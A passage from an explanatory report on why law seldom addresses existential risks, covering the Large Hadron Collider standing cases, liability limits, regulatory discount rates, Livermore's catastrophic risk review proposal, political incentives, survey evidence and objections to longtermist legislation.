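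Enforcement would also be difficult without a regulator, because companies use AI for research on their own premises. Much of the public evidence is available only because companies chose to disclose it, as Anthropic did when it released its figure of 26% and gave METR access. If Congress made the activity a crime, prosecutors could use such disclosures as evidence, which would give companies a reason to stop making them. A skinny bill would therefore need at least a duty to report automated research and inspectors who could check the reports.

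## Why so little law covers these risks

Most bills on existential risk have lapsed or stalled, and hardly any binding law covers some hazards, such as supervolcanoes and solar geoengineering. Researchers blame the rules of courts, the limits of liability, the way economists value the future, and politics. These explanations apply to different hazards, and some explain less than they seem to. Critics also argue that lawmakers have good reasons not to pass some of the missing laws.

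### Courts need an injured claimant

An American federal court will hear a case only if the person suing has standing. That person must normally show a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a favourable ruling would probably remedy. This test is hard to meet for extinction, because nobody can show an injury before it happens and nobody would be alive to sue afterwards.

The best-known attempts to stop a supposed extinction risk in court concerned the Large Hadron Collider, an underground ring near Geneva where the European physics laboratory CERN smashes particles together at record energies. Before it started, a few critics feared that a collision could create a tiny black hole that would grow until it swallowed the Earth. Opponents sued in Switzerland, but the case failed because a treaty gives CERN immunity there (Johnson, *The Black Hole Case*, 2009). They also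 asked the European Court of Human Rights to halt the launch. The court refused in a brief email without giving reasons, although it had yet to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life (Swissinfo, *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*).

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued CERN and the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. They argued that the agencies should first have prepared an environmental impact statement, which federal law requires before a "major Federal action". Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), because the American role was too small to meet that definition. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor did not decide whether the two men had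 standing. She accepted that the debate concerned more than just physicists, but thought it belonged in politics.

Wagner appealed, and this time the judges ruled on standing. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. It added that the case would have failed anyway, because the American government did not control the collider. The government's failure to write an impact statement therefore could not cause the destruction of the Earth, and a ruling against the government would not stop CERN. Even a victory would have achieved little, because the environmental statute, as Johnson notes, would only have required a pause while officials wrote the statement.

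The US Supreme Court had made such cases harder a year earlier, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*. Environmental groups argued that they had so many members that a change in forest rules would probably harm some of them. The majority rejected this statistical argument and required them to identify a particular member with a particular injury. The law professor Bradford Mank thought a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test. In a later article on the case, Mank (2010) expected the ruling to have its greatest effect in the Ninth Circuit, which had been more generous than other courts to people complaining that an agency had skipped a required procedure.

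Standing matters less in Germany, but the result there was the same. A German citizen living in Zurich asked the courts to make her government use its seat at CERN to limit the collider's energy. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), accepted that the right to life can oblige the state to act against a merely theoretical danger. The worse the possible harm, the lower the probability that triggers the duty. If a scientific project might cause harm on an "apocalyptic" scale, that outcome must be practically impossible according to current science.

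According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the judges nonetheless rejected her complaint because she had not coherently explained how the experiment could cause the disaster she feared. Most physicists thought that any black hole would evaporate at once. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without destroying the Earth. A few dissenters replied that nobody had disproved their models, but the court did not consider this enough. A court in North Rhine-Westphalia later relied on CERN's safety reports to reject another challenge, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

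The collider cases are therefore a poor test of how judges would treat a well-founded warning. A stronger claim, such as one against a nearby laboratory with a record of leaking dangerous viruses, might succeed even in the United States. But the judge would have to be willing to stop something because of a risk alone, which Johnson says American courts seldom do. In a case about extinction, the judge would have to predict whether the harm will happen at all. In an ordinary dispute over extra flights at an airport, everyone knows that the flights will make noise, and the judge only has to decide whether the neighbours have a right to quiet.

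Standing also cannot explain why legislators have done so little, because regulators and prosecutors can enforce a law without an injured claimant. American courts routinely issue restraining orders against domestic violence before anyone has been physically injured, because statutes allow them to. Johnson thinks it would have been easy to stop the collider if it had broken a binding safety standard for particle accelerators, but no such standard existed. The courts are weak partly because they have so little law to apply.

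### Liability and the size of the harm

The law often controls dangerous activities by making those who cause harm pay for it, which gives them a reason to be careful. This stops working when the harm is far larger than what they could pay.

Suppose a company's project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8 billion ÷ 10,000, or 800,000. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American agencies have used when assessing safety rules, the expected harm is $8 trillion. If the company has $100 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $100 billion ÷ 10,000, or $10 million. A precaution that cost $50 million and halved the risk would be worth $4 trillion to humanity but only $5 million to the company, so the company would have no financial reason to pay for it.

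Even the $10 million would not come from a lawsuit. Johnson remarks that suing CERN for damages after it had destroyed the planet would raise a practical problem but no legal one, since the company would lose its assets when everyone died.

A company's managers would also die in such a catastrophe, which ought to make them careful. But a manager who valued their own life at $10 million would put the cost of a 1 in 10,000 risk of death at only $1,000, far less than many executives could gain from a successful product. This calculation understates their caution, since most people also care about their families and about strangers, but it shows that self-interest is not a sufficient safeguard.

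Some legal scholars want courts to award extra damages after a small accident that could have been much worse. This would give companies a reason to act before a catastrophe, but the same ceiling applies. Even a lawsuit the company was certain to lose could cost it at most $100 billion, an eightieth of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance has a similar limit because no insurer could cover the deaths of billions of people.

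Liability remains useful against disasters that leave someone able to sue and a defendant able to pay. For larger disasters, governments have to set rules in advance, as they do for nuclear reactors, whose operators need a licence before they start. The limits of liability explain why ordinary accident law does not cover the largest risks, but not why legislators have required licences for reactors and not for other dangerous technologies.

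### Discounting distant harm

American agencies compare the costs and benefits of major regulations before adopting them. They discount later effects, partly because money invested today grows, so a smaller sum now can cover a larger cost later. A loss L that occurs in t years counts as L ÷ (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate.

Small differences in the rate have enormous effects over a century. The table applies three rates to the $8 trillion expected harm from a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction, assuming that the population and the value of a life stay constant.

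| Discount rate | Share of a loss that counts, 10 years away | Share that counts, 100 years away | Value today of removing the risk, 10 years away | Value today of removing the risk, 100 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 14% | $6.6 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 3% | 74% | 5% | $6.0 trillion | $416 billion |
| 7% | 51% | 0.1% | $4.1 trillion | $9 billion |

American agencies currently use the two higher rates. Circular A-4, the White House's instructions to agencies, recommended 3% and 7% in 2003. A November 2023 revision replaced both with 2%, with a gradually lower rate for more distant effects, reaching 1.1% for those between 2164 and 2172, according to the National Law Review. In January 2025, President Trump's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 text. They did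 so the next month, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

Environmental Protection Agency staff have since had to use rates that follow the order, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The White House also uses 7% when it adds up the costs and savings from the deregulation programme, according to *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations. The British Treasury's Green Book rates are close to the lower of the two American ones.

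Economists disagree about whether the same discount rate should apply to people not yet born. One common reason for discounting is that people are impatient, but the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, points out that "no one is impatiently waiting to be born". It concludes that how much to value later generations' consumption is mostly an ethical question. The Council of Economic Advisers (2017), which advises the US president, also saw "special ethical considerations" in comparing generations. *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* instead argues for discounting all effects consistently, and objects that advocates of a special low rate have framed the debate as being only about how far to lower the rate.

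Discounting explains less of the gap in the law than it first appears to. Even at a 7% discount rate, removing a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction a century from now would be worth about $9 billion today. Many researchers worry most about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI in the coming decades, when discounting makes much less difference. Cost-benefit analysis would often favour action on these hazards if it were applied to them.

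### Catastrophic risk review

The law professor Michael Livermore argues in *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) that officials seldom apply cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks, mainly because of the procedure rather than the method. An agency decides what to regulate, works out the costs and benefits of its proposal, and sends the analysis to OIRA. If the agency proposes nothing, there is nothing to analyse. The system therefore helps to stop bad rules, but with catastrophic risks the greater danger is usually that the government does too little.

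Courts have the same bias. A company can challenge a new regulation and often wins, while a citizen who complains that an agency has done nothing faces a burden of proof so high that Livermore calls the relevant provision "nearly a dead letter". The 2025 order adds another barrier by requiring agencies to identify at least ten old regulations to repeal for every new one. This would apply to a health agency's rule on risky virus research, unless the rule concerned national or homeland security, which the order exempts.

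Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a review of catastrophic risks across the government. Jotwell, an online review of legal scholarship, describes the draft executive order that would set up the review. Agencies would send preliminary plans to a working group, the public would comment, and the group would recommend regulations or legislation whose benefits exceeded their costs. The review could also recommend research subsidies. Livermore wants Congress to pay for extra staff because OIRA is already overstretched.

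There are small-scale precedents. Under President George W. Bush, OIRA sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters" urging them to act on particular problems, and one led to trans fat labels on food. Under President Obama, agencies had to review their old rules and found several hundred changes that were expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore admits that neither programme had overwhelming results and that the work may have distracted agencies from something more valuable.

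A harder problem is that cost-benefit analysis requires probabilities, and Willis and colleagues found too little evidence to give reliable ones for AI or engineered pandemics. Analysts can partly address this by calculating how much a measure would have to reduce the chance of a disaster to be worthwhile. Suppose a $1 billion programme to monitor new viruses might prevent a pandemic that would kill a million Americans, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million a life. The programme is worth the money if it lowers the chance of that pandemic by at least $1 billion ÷ $10 trillion, or 1 in 10,000. Officials may still disagree about whether it would, but they would have a specific claim to assess.

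No administration appears to have adopted the proposal. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act three months after Livermore published the proposal. The Act requires an assessment of the risks but not a comparison of the costs and benefits of reducing them.

### Politics and the present

Livermore also argues that catastrophic risks are neglected partly because often no single body is responsible for them. During COVID-19, federal, state and local bodies each controlled part of the American response. For advanced AI and engineered organisms, he found no lead agency. Agencies also cannot easily stretch old statutes to cover new hazards, because in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required them to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of major economic and political significance.

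Congress could supply that authority, but its members face elections every two or six years, and a president's term lasts four. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in a century is among the higher ones. If the risk is constant from year to year, the chance during one presidential term is 1 − (5/6)^(4/100), or about 0.7%. A president who did nothing would therefore have a better than 99% chance of leaving office before a catastrophe, and would probably have no visible success to show for spending billions on prevention instead.

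Short terms explain only part of this gap, because governments do regulate small risks. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so the average person's chance of dying this way in four years is about 0.05%. That is a fifteenth of 0.7%, yet road safety has its own federal agency. Voters are familiar with car crashes, whereas human extinction has no precedent, so psychology probably matters as much as the electoral calendar. Livermore cites evidence that people ignore probabilities below some threshold and avoid thinking about dangers that frighten them or that they feel helpless to prevent. But he adds that people tend to overestimate risks that are vivid or especially dreaded, and films have made several catastrophes vivid, so psychology could also lead people to overestimate these risks.

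Safety from extinction is also a global public good. Every country benefits from it, including those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. A programme that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, worth $80 billion at $10 million each. The United States, with about 340 million people, would receive $3.4 billion of that benefit, and a country of five million only $50 million. If the programme cost $10 billion, the benefit would exceed the cost for the world as a whole, but not for either country alone.

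If it cost $1 billion, however, the United States would gain by paying for the whole programme itself, even if it cared only about Americans. The argument therefore explains why small countries do little and why expensive projects need treaties, but it does not justify large countries' neglect of cheap measures. The United States already pays for much of the search for asteroids, for example, and everyone else benefits. American administrations have also disagreed about whether to count harm abroad. The Obama and Biden administrations included the whole world when they estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, while Trump's first administration preferred to count only damage in the United States.

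Rivalry makes cooperation even harder for weapons and AI. Two governments may both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each may fear that if it stops, the other will continue in secret. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme showed that this fear can be justified. The same fear underlies the objection that an American ban on superintelligence would let China take the lead.

Rivals can still make binding agreements if they can check compliance, as the United States and Russia did with New START, which provided for inspections. They may even cooperate because they are rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Rivalry explains much less well why there is no international food plan for volcanic winters, since such a plan would threaten no country's military position.

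Lobbying also affects some hazards more than others. A rule on AI imposes large costs on a few companies, which can afford lobbyists, while its benefits are spread thinly across everyone else. Livermore notes that companies may sometimes want regulation because it can keep out smaller competitors, but they may also prefer to avoid the costs and leave an unorganized public to bear the risk.

Lobbying only partly explains what happened in California. Legislators replaced the vetoed SB 1047 with a weaker law after intense lobbying, but Governor Newsom also gave substantive reasons for the veto, and it is hard to tell from outside which mattered more. Lobbying also does not always succeed. Many technology companies wanted a pause on state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against it. Lobbying explains almost none of the lack of law on asteroids and supervolcanoes, because no industry profits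 from them.

### Whether the public wants more protection

Two surveys by the legal scholars Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter suggest that the most straightforward explanation, a lack of public support, is wrong, at least in the abstract. The surveys covered more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world and more than 1,000 adults in the United States.

Both groups rated, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and how much it should. *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) reports that the desired rating for people living in the far future was roughly two and a half to three times the current one. This desired rating was about as high as respondents rated the current protection of people alive today. The gap between current and desired protection was larger than for any other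 group in the surveys, including animals, the environment and people in other countries. *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (Martínez and Winter, 2023) reports that support did not depend on gender, culture or politics.

Of the academics surveyed, 74.5% agreed that there are feasible and predictable legal ways to influence the world at least 100 years from now, and 40.9% thought so for 1,000 years. They were more confident about climate change (84%) than about AI (56%), according to Harris's summary of the survey. More than two-thirds saw some legal basis for people living in the next 100 years to sue in at least some cases, and more than half thought the same for people living later.

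That last finding is surprising because, Harris writes, courts have never allowed future generations to sue. The Supreme Court of the Philippines came close in 1993, when it let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and future generations. The academics may have been describing arguments they found plausible rather than cases they expected anyone to win.

The surveys have serious limits as evidence about politics. Respondents could award future people 70 points instead of 25 without giving anything up. They also wanted more protection for people alive today, and the academics wanted people alive today to be protected more than future generations. The rating questions concerned welfare in general, so respondents may have been thinking of clean rivers or pensions rather than extinction. The academics were also an unusual group, since 80.4% described themselves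 as at least somewhat liberal.

A voter can sincerely want the law to protect the far future and still choose a candidate because of rents or taxes. The surveys are therefore good evidence that the public is not hostile to such laws, but much weaker evidence that politicians would gain votes by passing them.

Constitutions show a similar gap between sentiment and law. According to Verfassungsblog, Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler found that about a third of the constitutions in force refer to future generations. Of these, 62% do so in connection with the environment, 35% in connection with natural resources and 22% without either theme, with some counted in more than one group. Only about 7% of all constitutions therefore refer to future generations in their own right.

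Such clauses seldom have much effect. Harris states that even strong constitutional protections go unenforced, but there is at least one important exception. Article 20a of Germany's constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with responsibility towards future generations. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court relied partly on this article when it found that the country's climate law left too much of the reduction in emissions until after 2030. The people who sued were alive and mostly young, so the court could protect the future without deciding that the unborn have standing.

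### The case for leaving some of the gap

Some of the missing laws might do more harm than good, because lawmakers who do not understand a risk may restrict the wrong activity. For example, if judges had stopped the Large Hadron Collider because of critics' fears, physicists would not have discovered the Higgs boson there in 2012. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that large experiments would be almost impossible if scientists first had to disprove every warning, and that citizens must accept the remaining risks that lie beyond present knowledge.

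A reader's comment below the Verfassungsblog article adds that without firm criteria for "securing the future", legislators can write little more than mission statements, which courts cannot apply. The commenter also objects that moral views change, so a law that protects what people value today may protect something their descendants do not want.

Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but it does not justify doing nothing. The German court itself required the state to use the available sources of knowledge, have experts analyse the risk, and take precautions if there was a scientifically plausible route to an apocalyptic outcome. Governments can also begin with measures that are easy to reverse or useful in many disasters, such as food reserves. The objection about changing values is strong against laws that promote a particular way of life but much weaker against laws to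 prevent extinction, because people have to exist before they can choose their own values.

Other critics fear the power that such laws would give to governments. A government can justify surveillance, secrecy and the suspension of ordinary rights by claiming to be saving humanity. The scholars Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry raised this concern about "existential security", which means treating humanity's survival as a security problem. They asked whether it would safeguard humanity or spread power across the globe. On the wider definition of existential risk, a permanent dictatorship is an existential catastrophe, so a badly designed emergency law could help cause one of the outcomes it was meant to prevent.

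The danger is real. ControlAI's draft, for example, would let a minister stop a company's work for six months at a time without a right of appeal. But the danger remains even if legislators write no such law. In June 2026 the American government used export controls that Congress had not designed for the purpose to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. In a real catastrophe, ministers would probably improvise much broader powers. Legislators can limit the danger by writing the powers beforehand, with published criteria, expiry dates and appeals. The objection also does not apply to many useful measures, such as looking for asteroids or monitoring volcanoes, which require no emergency powers.

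The last objection is that people alive now need the money more. Public health systems lack staff, and many children go hungry. If future lives count equally, as in Bostrom's calculation, this objection always fails. He equated cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point with saving a hundred million lives. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $1 quadrillion, about eight times the world's annual output, so his argument would justify almost any sacrifice.

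Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, accept that democratic governments cannot base policy on an argument with this implication. But they argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on prevention. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk would save 80 lives in expectation, worth $800 million. That is a normal sum for a public programme, and a government could compare it with what the same money would achieve in hospitals. Some expensive proposals would fail the comparison, but someone who cares only about the present generation still has a reason to support the cheaper ones, because an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war would kill people alive today.
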